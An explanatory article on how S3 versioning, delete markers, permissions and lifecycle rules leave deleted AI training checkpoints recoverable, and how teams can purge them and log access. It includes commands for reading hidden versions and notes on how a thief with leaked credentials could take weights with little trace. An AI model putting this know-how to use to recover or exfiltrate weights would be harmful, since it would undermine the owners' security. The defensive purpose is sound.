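# How object-store versioning and replication keep deleted model weights recoverable

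## Checkpoints, object storage and why old copies matter

Object storage keeps files on remote servers that a company either rents from a cloud provider or runs itself. Amazon S3 is the best-known service. Teams that train large AI models often use object storage for the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. During training, a job regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights together with the data needed to resume. Checkpoints accumulate so fast that most teams delete the older ones as they go. In many stores, however, a delete request only hides the data. Anyone who has the right permissions and knows how to request the data can still read it, sometimes for a few days and sometimes for as long as the account exists.

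### Buckets, keys and versions

An object store has one level, unlike the nested folders on a laptop. The user creates a bucket, which is a named container, and puts objects into it. An object is a file's contents plus its metadata, and its key is its full name within the bucket. A key such as `run7/step-12000/shard-0417` looks like a path, and the S3 web console shows it as nested folders, but the slashes are only characters in the name. Deleting the "folder" `run7/step-12000/` means deleting every object whose key begins with those characters.

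By default, when a job writes to a key that already exists in an S3 bucket, the new data replaces the old. AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains that if versioning is turned on for the bucket, S3 instead stores the new data as another version under the same key and gives it a unique version ID that only S3 can generate. An ordinary read returns the current version, normally the newest. Older (noncurrent) versions stay in the bucket, and a read request that includes their version ID returns them. Deleting a file in a versioned bucket also leaves its data in place, because S3 only puts an empty delete marker in front of it.

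Each version is a complete copy rather than a record of changes, and AWS charges for it in full, so three versions of a 14 GB file cost as much as three 14 GB files. For someone trying to get rid of weights, this matters more than the cost, because anyone who finds an old version of a weight file has the whole file. Versioning also protects objects that were already in the bucket when it was turned on. They keep their contents, have the version ID "null", and from then on survive an ordinary overwrite or delete.

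### Why training jobs save so often

Checkpoints exist because training runs crash. According to *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), a checkpoint usually contains the model's parameters, the optimizer's state and a record of progress, and a job that fails usually loses everything since its last successful save. Failures are routine at scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report by the AI infrastructure company Lablup, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. On the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup studied, 23 runs ended abnormally, one for every 56 hours of training, and lost about an hour of work each on average.

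Saving more often loses less work per crash but spends more time on saving. The standard way to balance the two is the Young/Daly model, which puts the best interval at

T = √(2δM)

where δ is the time one save takes and M is the mean time between failures. With δ at 18 seconds and M at 56.2 hours, Lablup gets an optimum of about 45 minutes. The team in fact saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes. For deletion the term to watch is δ. When engineers make saving faster, the best interval shrinks and a run of the same length leaves more copies behind. Inclusion AI's *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on a model family that includes the 1-trillion-parameter Ling-1T, records a cut in save time from 269 seconds to 30. By the formula, a ninefold cut shortens the best interval threefold. Ling-1T saved every 48 minutes.

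A checkpoint is of little use if it is lost along with the machine that wrote it. The training system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) writes its full checkpoint to the node's own disk because that takes only about 70 seconds, even though the checkpoint will be lost if the node has to be replaced. Teams that want to avoid that risk write to storage outside the node. Lablup's cluster used a network file system, and the experiments in *DataStates-LLM* (2026) used Lustre, a file system built for supercomputers. In the cloud, an object store is the natural choice because any machine with credentials can reach it, nobody has to buy capacity in advance, and a terabyte costs less than on a fast shared disk.

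The same conveniences remove the pressure to clean up. A full disk stops a job until somebody deletes things properly, but an S3 bucket never fills. *BatchWeave* (2026) measured this effect on a small scale in a system that keeps training data in an object store. Two otherwise identical runs of 1,010 steps both marked used data as finished with, but only one then physically deleted it. That run never held more than 9.76 GiB, while the other grew steadily to 34.85 GiB. These were tiny volumes of training data, but checkpoints also accumulate until something physically removes them.

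### What a checkpoint contains and how large it is

Most large models train in mixed precision. The bulk of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes per parameter. Many updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight, so the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights, usually a variant of Adam) also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, at 4 bytes per parameter. Adam adds two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each. The master copy and the averages together add 12 bytes per parameter, and *TierCheck* (2026) gives the total as 2Φ + 12Φ = 14Φ bytes for a model with Φ parameters.

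At 1 trillion parameters, then, the 16-bit weights take 2 TB, the optimizer state takes 12 TB and the checkpoint takes 14 TB.

*LLMTailor* (2026) also puts a checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. It explains that a job can't just leave out the running averages, because training that resumes without them can spike or turn noisy. Some accounts, including *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), give 16 bytes per parameter instead of 14 because they count memory during training. The extra 2 bytes hold gradients, which the job doesn't need to save because it recomputes them at every step.

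The 12 bytes of "optimizer state" include a higher-precision, 32-bit master copy of the weights. In the checkpoint layout that *LLMTailor* describes, this copy is stored in the optimizer file. Deleting the files labeled as model weights therefore doesn't delete the model if the optimizer files remain, because rounding the master copy to 16 bits recovers the weights.

Fourteen bytes per parameter is common, but checkpoint sizes vary. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compresses the optimizer's numbers and cuts checkpoint sizes by more than half. Measured checkpoints can still be close to the textbook size. The cluster in the Lablup report was training a 102-billion-parameter model and wrote about 1,295 GB per checkpoint, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. It saved every 2.23 hours during the main phase of training and made 523 saves over 55 days. Storage in use rose from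 about 450 TB to 963 TB, mostly because of accumulated checkpoints. The 523 saves add up to about 677 TB, so the growth in storage equals roughly three quarters of the data saved. These checkpoints were files on a shared file system, where anyone who listed the directory could see them.

### An example run

A hypothetical training job for a model with 1 trillion parameters saves a checkpoint every two hours for 30 days. The job splits each checkpoint into 1,000 files, or shards, because many machines in a large run write their own pieces in parallel. Each checkpoint has its own step number, which the job includes in the files' keys. After each save, a cleanup script deletes all but the newest five checkpoints.

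| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one checkpoint | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | 14 TB |
| Size of one file | 14 TB ÷ 1,000 | 14 GB |
| Checkpoints written | 12 a day × 30 days | 360 |
| Data written | 360 × 14 TB | 5,040 TB |
| Files written | 360 × 1,000 | 360,000 |
| Visible at the end | 5 × 14 TB | 70 TB |
| Deleted by the script | 355 × 14 TB | 4,970 TB |

The two-hour interval is close to the one Lablup measured but longer than Ling-1T's. Checkpointing every 48 minutes would produce 900 checkpoints over the same 30 days, or 12,600 TB at 14 TB each.

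An ordinary listing of this bucket the day after the run ends shows five checkpoints totaling 70 TB, whether or not versioning was on. The other 355 checkpoints, which total 4,970 TB, are gone if versioning was off, but are still stored if it was on and nothing else has removed them.

### What one forgotten copy is worth

A thief needs only the 16-bit weights to run the model, and these take up 2 of those 14 TB. The optimizer state is used to continue training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, identifies two other things a thief would need. One is the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief may be able to infer from them. The other is computing power to run the model, which the report puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training GPT-4, by comparison,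 reportedly cost $78 million.

RAND observed that weights can be stolen from an otherwise comprehensively secure system if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. It therefore advised centralizing all copies on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems. RAND placed this advice at the second of its five security levels, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professional attackers, and called it a prerequisite for many other controls. The advice drew on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed mainly about the higher ones.

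The size of a forgotten checkpoint protects it only if someone is watching the traffic, and people rarely watch data they believe they have deleted. RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes copying them easier to notice or prevent, but 2 TB crosses a 10-gigabit link in about 27 minutes at full speed. A thief would gain little from an early checkpoint, because a model from the third day of a run is much worse than the finished one. Late checkpoints are more useful to a thief, and the cleanup script in the example deletes checkpoints right up to the last day. Intermediate checkpoints can also be valuable to the team that trained them. Inclusion AI merged checkpoints instead of gradually reducing the learning rate, as is usual, and reports average gains of 1 to 2 percent across benchmarks. A team that works this way has good reason to keep old checkpoints.

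RAND returned to the subject two years later in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) focus on the know-how behind AI systems, which lives in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They argue that weights are easier to protect because they are concrete files in well-defined locations, so a developer can centralize them on secured servers. They also note that a stolen weight file gives its new owner a working model at once, with no further research.

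The contrast with know-how is sound, but versioning makes the easier case harder than it looks. In the example run, every checkpoint went to one bucket. A team could lock down and monitor that bucket as RAND advised in 2024 and still hold 355 checkpoints that it believes it destroyed. Centralizing storage narrows the search to one place, but the team still has to find out how many copies are there.

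### Why versioning is so often on

Versioning is off by default, but there are good reasons to turn it on. If someone deletes the wrong checkpoint, or a script overwrites a good checkpoint with a corrupt one, engineers can recover the earlier data. Versioning also limits the damage from ransomware. When an intruder overwrites a company's files with encrypted ones, the originals remain as noncurrent versions, and the company can restore them unless the intruder also had permission to delete versions and did so.

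Security Hub, an AWS service that checks customers' accounts for weaknesses, also treats disabled versioning on a bucket as a misconfiguration. AWS's *Remediating exposures for Amazon S3 buckets* recommends turning it on for important data that would be difficult or impossible to recreate, which describes a checkpoint that took weeks on thousands of GPUs to produce. The same passage suggests considering lifecycle rules, which expire old versions after a set time, but the listed remedy is to enable versioning. A team working through a long list of findings may well do that without adding lifecycle rules.

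Other S3 features also require versioning. Replication, which automatically copies new objects to a second bucket, requires it on both buckets. Object Lock, which prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting an object version for a fixed period, needs it too, as does the option to demand a second authentication factor before a version can be permanently deleted. A team that wanted a backup in another region may therefore end up with a versioned checkpoint bucket without ever having decided to keep its deleted weights.

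## What a delete request does and who can undo it

A cleanup script usually sends S3 a delete request with only a bucket name and a key, which AWS calls a simple delete. A version delete also includes a version ID and permanently removes that version. Most tools send simple deletes, including `aws s3 rm`, the standard command for removing S3 files from a terminal. Whether a simple delete destroys anything depends on the bucket's versioning setting, which has three states: never enabled, enabled and suspended. A team can suspend versioning after enabling it, but can't return the bucket to the never-enabled state.

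### One file in three buckets

The file `run7/step-12000/shard-0417` holds 14 GB, a thousandth of one checkpoint from the example run. The table shows what S3 stores under that key before and after a simple delete. A1 and M1 stand in for the long IDs that S3 generates.

| Versioning | When the job wrote the file | Before the delete | After the delete | Data still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enabled | Any time | null (14 GB) | Nothing | No |
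| Enabled | With versioning on | A1 (14 GB) | Marker M1, A1 (14 GB) | Yes |
| Enabled | Before versioning | null (14 GB) | Marker M1, null (14 GB) | Yes |
| Suspended | With versioning on | A1 (14 GB) | Marker null, A1 (14 GB) | Yes |
| Suspended | Before versioning or after suspension | null (14 GB) | Marker null | No |

If a bucket has never had versioning, a delete removes the file and nobody can get it back from S3. With versioning enabled, a simple delete can't permanently remove anything, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*. S3 instead adds a delete marker, which has its own ID and becomes the current version. A lifecycle rule that expires current versions also adds a delete marker.

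Suspending versioning changes only what happens to versions with the ID "null". According to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*, a simple delete in such a bucket adds a delete marker with the ID "null" and removes the key's existing null version, if there is one. Otherwise, it removes nothing. When an object is overwritten, the new data takes the null ID and replaces any earlier null version, while versions with their own IDs stay.

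Suppose the team in the example notices its storage bill and suspends versioning at the end of day 15. By then the job has written 180 checkpoints, all with version IDs. The script has already hidden 175 of them behind delete markers, and it hides the other five over the next ten hours. The job then writes 180 more checkpoints with the null ID. Because versioning is suspended, the script's deletes destroy 175 of these, which would have been more useful to a thief than the earlier ones. The last five remain visible. An ordinary listing at the end of the run shows 70 TB, just as it would have without the suspension, but the bucket also holds 180 complete hidden checkpoints, or 2,520 TB, all from the first half of the run.

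S3 also has directory buckets, which are built for fast access from nearby machines. They don't support versioning, according to *GetObject*, AWS's reference page for read requests. A delete there works as in the first row of the table.

### What the caller sees

In all of these buckets, S3 returns HTTP status 204 (No Content) for a simple delete, the usual response to a successful delete. If S3 has added a marker, the response also includes the header `x-amz-delete-marker: true` and the marker's version ID. The documentation of T-Systems, which runs an S3-compatible store, shows a sample of this response. A script that checks only the status code therefore gets the same result whether S3 destroyed 14 GB or added an empty marker.

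The web console was no clearer when Laminar, a security vendor, tried it for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Versioning in Cloud Environments* (2023). The delete dialog didn't warn that the file would remain, and the bucket looked empty afterwards, but the deleted files reappeared when Laminar switched on "Show versions". Laminar sold tools for finding forgotten data, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but anyone with a test bucket can repeat the demonstration.

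AWS's *Working with delete markers* sets out how S3 answers later requests. For the file in the second row of the table, the answers are these:

| Request after the delete | Response |
|---|---|
| Read the key without a version ID | 404 (Not Found), with `x-amz-delete-marker: true` |
| Read the key with the marker's ID, M1 | 405 (Method Not Allowed), with the same header and the time S3 created the marker |
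| Read the key with the old version's ID, A1 | 200 (OK) and the full 14 GB |
| List the bucket in the ordinary way | The key is absent |
| List the bucket's versions | Both M1 and A1 appear |

The header on the 404 shows that the key's current version is a delete marker, but many programs report only that the file wasn't found. S3 never sends this header with the value "false", so it is either true or missing. If it is missing, the key has no delete marker as its current version. The file may never have existed, or somebody may have removed every version and marker under that key.

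A 403 (Access Denied) response doesn't show whether an object has been deleted, because S3 also returns it for a missing object if the caller lacks permission to list the bucket. An engineer checking on a deletion needs that permission to interpret the response.

For billing, a marker's size is the length of its key, so the example's 26-character key gives a 26-byte marker. The cleanup script leaves 355,000 such markers in the fully versioned bucket. They take up about 9 MB, and 4,970 TB of checkpoints are still stored beneath them. A script that retries after a timeout can easily send the same simple delete twice, which adds a second marker on top of the first.

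### Overwriting a fixed key

Some training jobs save every checkpoint to the same keys, such as `run7/latest/shard-0417`, rather than numbering each one by step, so that a restarted job can always find the latest one. In a bucket with versioning enabled, all the earlier checkpoints remain stored as older versions of those keys.

If the example run had worked this way, its bucket would list one 14 TB checkpoint but also hold 359 older versions totaling 5,026 TB. Nobody would have sent a delete request, so the bucket would contain no delete markers, and a read would return the newest save with a 200 status rather than a 404. The only hint of the older versions in the response would be the version ID, which S3 includes in a header.

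To reassemble an older checkpoint, somebody has to pick the right version of each of the 1,000 files, because files from different saves don't form a working model. This is easy because the version listing shows when each version was saved, and the saves are two hours apart.

A simple delete of `run7/latest/shard-0417` puts one delete marker in front of 360 versions. If a version delete removes the current version instead, S3 makes the next newest version current, so the save from two hours earlier appears in its place.

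Some training frameworks use "latest" only as the name of a small text file that holds the newest step number, so overwriting it leaves behind old step numbers but no weights.

### Deleting one version permanently

To destroy the 14 GB in the example, somebody has to send a version delete for A1. In the console, this means opening the file's list of versions, selecting A1 and typing "permanently delete" to confirm. AWS warns that nobody can undo this. The marker M1 remains until somebody or a lifecycle rule removes it. AWS's *Managing delete markers* calls a marker with no versions left behind it an expired object delete marker. It still shows the file's name, but there is nothing to recover.

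AWS's instructions include a short Python function for deleting all versions of one object. The function selects versions by prefix, so it matches every key that begins with the given characters. If called on a text file named `run7/latest`, it would also destroy every version of `run7/latest/shard-0417` and the other 999 shards. An engineer who wants to delete a single file should compare the full key before deleting anything.

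### Two ways to recover the file

One way to recover the 14 GB is to read the old version directly. The other is to remove the marker so that the file becomes visible again. With AWS's command-line tool, the requests look like this:

```
# List the versions and delete markers
aws s3api list-object-versions --bucket BUCKET \
  --prefix run7/step-12000/shard-0417

# Read the old version
aws s3api get-object --bucket BUCKET \
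  --key run7/step-12000/shard-0417 --version-id A1 shard-0417

# Or remove the marker
aws s3api delete-object --bucket BUCKET \
  --key run7/step-12000/shard-0417 --version-id M1
```

Reading A1 changes nothing in the bucket. The marker stays in place, so colleagues who list the bucket or try to open the file still find it missing. The read request also accepts a byte range, so a caller can fetch only part of the file. If each 14 GB shard contains both 16-bit weights and optimizer state, a caller who knows where the weights begin and end needs only about 2 GB of each shard to run the model.

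If the old version has moved to one of S3's archive storage classes, recovery is slower because the caller first has to ask S3 to restore a temporary copy. If the team encrypted the file with a key held in AWS's key management service, the caller also needs permission to use that key. This adds protection only if the team grants key permissions more sparingly than bucket permissions.

AWS recommends undoing an accidental delete by removing the marker. This is itself a version delete, aimed at M1 instead of A1. AWS explains that the second newest version then becomes current and the object is available again. The file reappears in ordinary listings, and anyone who could read it before the delete can read it again. If a retrying script left several markers, all those newer than the data must be removed. Restoring a whole checkpoint this way takes at least 1,000 marker removals, which a few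 lines of code can do.

Somebody who restores a file, copies it and then deletes it again leaves a small trace, because S3 dates each delete marker. In the example run, the script deletes a checkpoint when the fifth newer one arrives, so each marker should be dated about ten hours after the checkpoint it hides. A marker dated weeks later means that somebody, or the script on a later pass, deleted the file again, but the date doesn't show who did it.

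### Permissions for listing, reading and deleting versions

AWS has separate permissions for working with current files and working with versions:

| What the caller does | Permission needed | Wildcards that include it |
|---|---|---|
| List current files | `s3:ListBucket` | `s3:List*` |
| List versions and markers | `s3:ListBucketVersions` | `s3:List*` |
| Read the current version | `s3:GetObject` | `s3:Get*`, `s3:GetObject*` |
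| Read a version by its ID | `s3:GetObjectVersion` | `s3:Get*`, `s3:GetObject*` |
| Send a simple delete | `s3:DeleteObject` | `s3:Delete*`, `s3:DeleteObject*` |
| Delete a version or remove a marker | `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` | `s3:Delete*`, `s3:DeleteObject*` |

S3's permission names are easy to confuse. The ListObjectVersions operation requires a permission with a different name, `s3:ListBucketVersions`, as AWS's *ListObjectVersions* points out. Reading an object by version ID requires `s3:GetObjectVersion` but not `s3:GetObject`, so revoking only `s3:GetObject` doesn't stop a former team member from reading old versions.

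This separation lets a team give a cleanup script only `s3:DeleteObject`, so that it can hide checkpoints but can't destroy them. This limits the damage from a bug or a stolen credential, but it also means somebody with broader permissions has to purge the weights. To prevent hiding too, the team has to deny more permissions. AWS's *DeleteObject* advises denying `s3:DeleteObject`, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` and the permission to change lifecycle rules, because a lifecycle rule can delete files on somebody's behalf.

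Wildcards in a policy undo this separation of permissions. Suppose an administrator wants to let researchers read the five current checkpoints and writes a policy that allows `s3:Get*` and `s3:List*`. The asterisk matches any ending, so the policy also allows `s3:GetObjectVersion` and `s3:ListBucketVersions`, and the researchers can read all 360 checkpoints. AWS's ready-made read-only policy, AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess, uses both wildcards and applies to every bucket in the account. A policy that allows `s3:*` also grants the right to remove delete markers and destroy versions.

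An administrator can find out what a pattern matches by comparing it with AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3*, which lists the permission behind each operation. Permissions to list apply to the bucket and permissions to read apply to the objects in it, so a policy that covers only the objects doesn't allow anyone to list versions, even if it grants `s3:*`.

A caller who can read versions but can't list them needs to know the version ID. S3's IDs are usually too long to guess, but S3 returns the ID with every ordinary upload or download in a versioned bucket, and programs may also log it. A file older than the bucket's versioning has the ID "null", so anyone with `s3:GetObjectVersion` can read it after it is deleted without looking up an ID. A delete marker created while versioning is suspended also has the ID "null", so anyone with `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` can remove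 it just as easily.

The safest fix is to name the permissions exactly. Where that is impractical, an administrator can add an explicit deny for `s3:GetObjectVersion`, which overrides any wildcard. The deny also has to cover `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` for the same people, because anyone who can remove a delete marker can make the old version current and then read it with plain `s3:GetObject`.

AWS also states that only the bucket owner can delete a specified version. The owner is an AWS account, and its administrators grant the right to users and roles through `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`. The owner can also require a second authentication factor for version deletes, a setting called MFA Delete. Removing a delete marker is a version delete, so the setting also blocks that method of recovery for anyone without the second factor. It does not prevent someone from reading the old version by its ID.

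### Whether old versions keep their access settings

Most access rules today are policies that name buckets and keys. A policy that allows `s3:GetObjectVersion` on `run7/*` covers every version under those keys, old and new, unless it includes a condition on version IDs.

S3 also has an older mechanism, the access control list (ACL), which attaches permissions to a single object. According to AWS's *Configuring versioned object permissions*, each version of an object has its own owner and ACL. A request for an object's ACL returns only the current version's ACL unless the caller gives a version ID.

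This can leave a file public after everyone believes it is gone. For example, an engineer might upload a weight file with an ACL that lets anyone read it, notice the mistake and overwrite the file with a private copy. The file's ACL would then appear private, but the old version would keep its public ACL, and a stranger who noted its ID during an earlier download could still fetch it without an AWS account. A simple delete doesn't help either, because the marker has no ACL and the old version keeps its own. Laminar therefore advised removing exposed versions one by one.

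Since April 2023, AWS has disabled ACLs and blocked public access by default in new buckets. Older buckets keep the settings they had. A team that disables ACLs on an older bucket cancels all its ACL grants at once, on old object versions as well as current ones, which is quicker than checking each version and less likely to miss one.

### Which logs record a read of an old version

A team that finds 355 checkpoints it thought it had destroyed will want to know whether anyone has read them. S3 can log reads, but it doesn't by default.

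CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, automatically keeps 90 days of management events. These include changes to a bucket's settings, so the team can see whether somebody enabled or suspended versioning in that period. Reads and deletes of individual objects are data events, which CloudTrail records only if somebody has turned on logging for them. AWS charges extra for this.

The alternative is S3 server access logging, which is also off by default. For each request, it writes a line to a bucket the team chooses, recording the time, requester, key and bytes sent. AWS delivers these lines on a best-effort basis, often hours later, and doesn't promise to log every request. The logs are good enough to show a large download of many files, but a missing entry doesn't prove that a particular file was never read.

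Both logs can show whether a read was of an old version, because the caller has to put the version ID in the request. They also record version deletes, including the removal of delete markers. If both logs were off when somebody read the old checkpoints, turning them on afterwards won't recover a record of those reads. The monthly bill might show an unusual amount of outgoing data, but not which files or whose credentials were involved.

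A large training job reads and writes many thousands of objects, so logging every request is expensive and produces very large logs. A cheaper option is to log only the bucket that holds checkpoints and set an alert for any read that includes a version ID. Such reads should be rare, because ordinary training code reads the current version.

### What strangers do with exposed buckets

Strangers can't read old versions in a private bucket without credentials, but they can find public buckets, and researchers have used decoys to measure how quickly. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, by Izhikevich, Voelker and colleagues, describes a pilot with 112 public S3 buckets that ran for six months from February 2022. The researchers named 48 of the buckets after organizations such as Tesla and the FBI, plus a word such as "production". Another 40 had random names,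 half of which the researchers leaked through GitHub, Twitter and other channels. Every bucket held the same nine publicly readable files, including a fake client list and a fake private key.

Visitors came from 6,567 IP addresses, and one of them listed the contents of a bucket within 40 minutes. Of 12,233 pairings of a bucket with an address, 59 percent involved only a check that the bucket existed and 29 percent only a listing of its files. More than 700 addresses tried to download something, but the first successful download came after 27 days. Buckets named after companies drew an average of 1.63 addresses a day, compared with 0.46 for buckets whose random names had been leaked. The team concluded that scanners look for particular organizations, which would put a bucket named after a well-known AI company at greater risk.

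A second experiment tested what visitors do with the files they take. In October 2022, the researchers set up 120 buckets named after 60 Fortune 500 companies and left them up for a month. Each contained a document with login details for a decoy server. Visitors from 182 addresses downloaded it, and eight of them made over 3,000 attempts to log in. One visitor wrote to the supposed owner to report the problem and asked for a reward.

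Izhikevich and colleagues enabled versioning in the pilot only to track how visitors changed the files they uploaded themselves. They do not report any visitor listing or reading old versions. Their breakdown of visits has no category for this, but it does not itemize about 3 percent of visits.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the document every hour with one under a new name. One visitor who had listed a bucket came back almost 24 hours later for a document that was no longer there and got an error. The visitor listed the bucket again within ten seconds, then took the new document. If versioning was on in these buckets too, the deleted document still existed. But taking the new document was easier than recovering the old one, so the episode is weak evidence of what a thief would do when the deleted file is the only copy.

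A thief needs credentials to take weights from a private bucket, and public buckets contain some. In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) started with a commercial index of about 453,000 open buckets at four cloud providers, 316,000 of them at AWS. They spent 48 days downloading ten types of file that often contain passwords or access keys, such as configuration files and scripts. They extracted possible secrets from about 9 million files and tested each one without disturbing the service behind it.

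They found 215 secrets that still worked, in 192 files, or 0.0036 percent of the distinct files. They call this a lower bound because they searched for a limited set of secrets. Of the 215, 100 were AWS access tokens. One set of AWS credentials, from a government-sector bucket, gave access to 230 other buckets, some of which appeared to hold backups. If a leaked token belongs to a user with a policy like the read-only one above, whoever finds it can read the deleted checkpoints as well as the current ones.

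Working with a volunteer security organization, the researchers reported 160 of the leaks to the owners, who acted on 95. In 25 of those cases, the owners restricted access to the file or bucket but left the secret valid. This is a weak remedy because anyone who already has a copy of the secret can still use it. It is weaker still if the owner only deleted the file from a versioned bucket that remained public, since an old version may have stayed readable.

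El Yadmani and colleagues don't describe checking for old versions, either when they collected files or when they monitored the repairs. Their method also couldn't have found large weight files, because they skipped anything over 100 MB and one shard in the example run is 140 times that size. The study is good evidence that working credentials are publicly exposed, but it doesn't show how many deleted files the same buckets still held.

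As of October 2026, there appears to be no public case of anyone stealing model weights by reading a noncurrent version. That is weak evidence of safety, because the logs that would reveal such a theft are off by default and owners often miss intrusions. El Yadmani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 46 percent of the owners of misconfigured buckets didn't notice that somebody had exploited their storage. A company that did discover such a theft might also report it without mentioning that the weights came from deleted files.

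## Writing lifecycle rules that remove old checkpoints

The cleanup script in the example run only hides old checkpoints, but S3 can destroy them automatically if the bucket has a lifecycle rule. According to AWS's *Lifecycle configuration elements*, a rule consists of a filter that selects objects and one or more actions that S3 takes when those objects reach a certain age. Each bucket has one lifecycle configuration, which can hold up to 1,000 rules. A new rule also applies to objects already in the bucket, so a team that discovers 355 forgotten checkpoints can add a rule to remove them.

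### Four lifecycle actions

| Action | What S3 does in a versioned bucket | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| `Expiration` with a number of days | Puts a delete marker in front of the current version | All the data |
| `NoncurrentVersionExpiration` | Permanently deletes noncurrent versions | The current version or delete marker |
| `Expiration` with `ExpiredObjectDeleteMarker` | Removes delete markers that have no versions behind them | Nothing under that key |
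| `AbortIncompleteMultipartUpload` | Deletes the pieces of uploads that never finished | All completed files |

In a bucket that has never had versioning, S3 permanently removes a file when it expires. In a versioned bucket, expiration only hides the file, as a simple delete does. If a team writes an expiry rule and later enables versioning, perhaps to satisfy a security check, S3 will start hiding the checkpoints it used to destroy, even though nobody has edited the rule.

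To destroy hidden checkpoints, the team needs `NoncurrentVersionExpiration`, which the S3 console labels "Permanently delete noncurrent versions of objects". An answer in the AWS re:Post thread *s3 lifecycle rule failed to delete expire noncurrent object* explains that this action also works while versioning is suspended, and on versions with the ID "null". It would therefore clear the 180 hidden checkpoints from the bucket whose owners suspended versioning on day 15.

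### A complete rule

This configuration removes what the script in the example leaves behind:

```
{
  "Rules": [
    {
      "ID": "purge-deleted-checkpoints",
      "Status": "Enabled",
      "Filter": { "Prefix": "run7/" },
      "NoncurrentVersionExpiration": { "NoncurrentDays": 1 },
      "Expiration": { "ExpiredObjectDeleteMarker": true },
      "AbortIncompleteMultipartUpload": { "DaysAfterInitiation": 1 }
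    }
  ]
}
```

The `ID` names the rule. `Status` must be "Enabled" for S3 to apply the rule. S3 ignores a disabled rule but keeps it in the configuration, so someone skimming may think it is active. The `Filter` line limits the rule to keys that begin with `run7/`.

With `NoncurrentDays` set to 1, the lowest value S3 accepts, `NoncurrentVersionExpiration` makes a version eligible for permanent deletion one day after it stops being current. The newest five checkpoints are still current versions, so S3 does not delete them.

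Once S3 has deleted the 14 GB of data behind a delete marker, the marker no longer hides anything, and the `Expiration` line makes S3 remove it. The markers contain no weights, but 355,000 of them clutter the version listing that an engineer has to read to check the purge. The last line applies to unfinished uploads.

The rule sets no number of days under `Expiration` because S3 expires each key based on its own age. When every checkpoint has different keys, a lifecycle rule can't keep only the newest five checkpoints. If the rule expired current versions after seven days, S3 would hide the final checkpoint a week after the run ended. The script has to choose which checkpoints to delete, and the rule then makes the deletion permanent.

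When the team no longer wants any checkpoint from the run, it can delete the last five by hand and let the same rule remove what remains. Alternatively, it can add `Expiration` with a number of days, but in a second rule, because S3 doesn't accept `Days` and `ExpiredObjectDeleteMarker` together in one rule (AWS, *Examples of S3 Lifecycle configurations*). In AWS re:Post's *removing expired delete markers how does it work*, a user who ran into this problem describes a working pair of rules. One expires current versions after 100 days and deletes noncurrent ones a day later, and the other removes leftover delete markers and unfinished uploads.

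An engineer applies the configuration with AWS's command-line tool:

```
# Show the rules the bucket already has
aws s3api get-bucket-lifecycle-configuration --bucket BUCKET

# Replace them with the rules in the file
aws s3api put-bucket-lifecycle-configuration --bucket BUCKET \
  --lifecycle-configuration file://lifecycle.json
```

The second command replaces the bucket's entire lifecycle configuration. If the bucket already has rules for other runs, the engineer has to copy them into the file first, or S3 will stop applying them.

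A lifecycle rule also lets a team delete old versions without giving anyone `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, because S3 carries out lifecycle actions internally. AWS's *Expiring objects* notes that the rules still work when the bucket's policy denies every action to everyone. Whoever can edit the lifecycle configuration then controls deletion, and can destroy old versions by adding a rule or preserve them by disabling one. CloudTrail records these edits by default.

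### Unfinished uploads

In a multipart upload, the client sends a large file to S3 in separate parts, then sends a request to join them. AWS's command-line tool does this by default for files over 8 MB, according to *Amazon S3*, a guide from Infracost, which sells software for tracking cloud costs. If the job crashes before sending that request, the parts stay in the bucket and AWS charges for them. Neither an ordinary listing nor a version listing shows them, because S3 lists unfinished uploads separately.

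A crash during a save could leave up to 1,000 unfinished uploads, with parts totaling almost 14 TB. At the failure rate Lablup measured, the example run would crash about 13 times in 30 days. If each save took ten minutes to upload, about one of those crashes would happen during an upload.

Nobody can read the parts of an unfinished multipart upload directly, but anyone who can list them and write to the bucket can have S3 join those that arrived. If the job sent every part of a shard and crashed just before the final request, joining them produces the complete shard.

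The expiry actions don't remove the parts left by incomplete multipart uploads. AWS's *Configuring a bucket lifecycle configuration to delete incomplete multipart uploads* recommends a rule with `AbortIncompleteMultipartUpload` and uses seven days in its example. One day is enough for the example run, since an upload still unfinished many saves later has almost certainly failed. The action doesn't affect completed uploads.

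### Leaving out the noncurrent rule

AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon S3 Lifecycle issues* explains why a customer's object count can rise after they set up lifecycle rules. In its example, a versioned bucket holds 100 objects and has a rule that expires current versions after seven days. After the seventh day, the count is 200, because S3 has added 100 delete markers and kept all 100 objects as noncurrent versions.

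The same rule would help even less in the example run. After the last save, the bucket holds 360,000 files and 355,000 delete markers. S3 takes no action on a key if its current version is a delete marker and older versions remain, so the rule wouldn't affect any of the 355 hidden checkpoints. Within about a week, S3 would also hide the final five checkpoints, which the team wanted to keep. An ordinary listing would then show an empty bucket, even though it still held all 5,040 TB.

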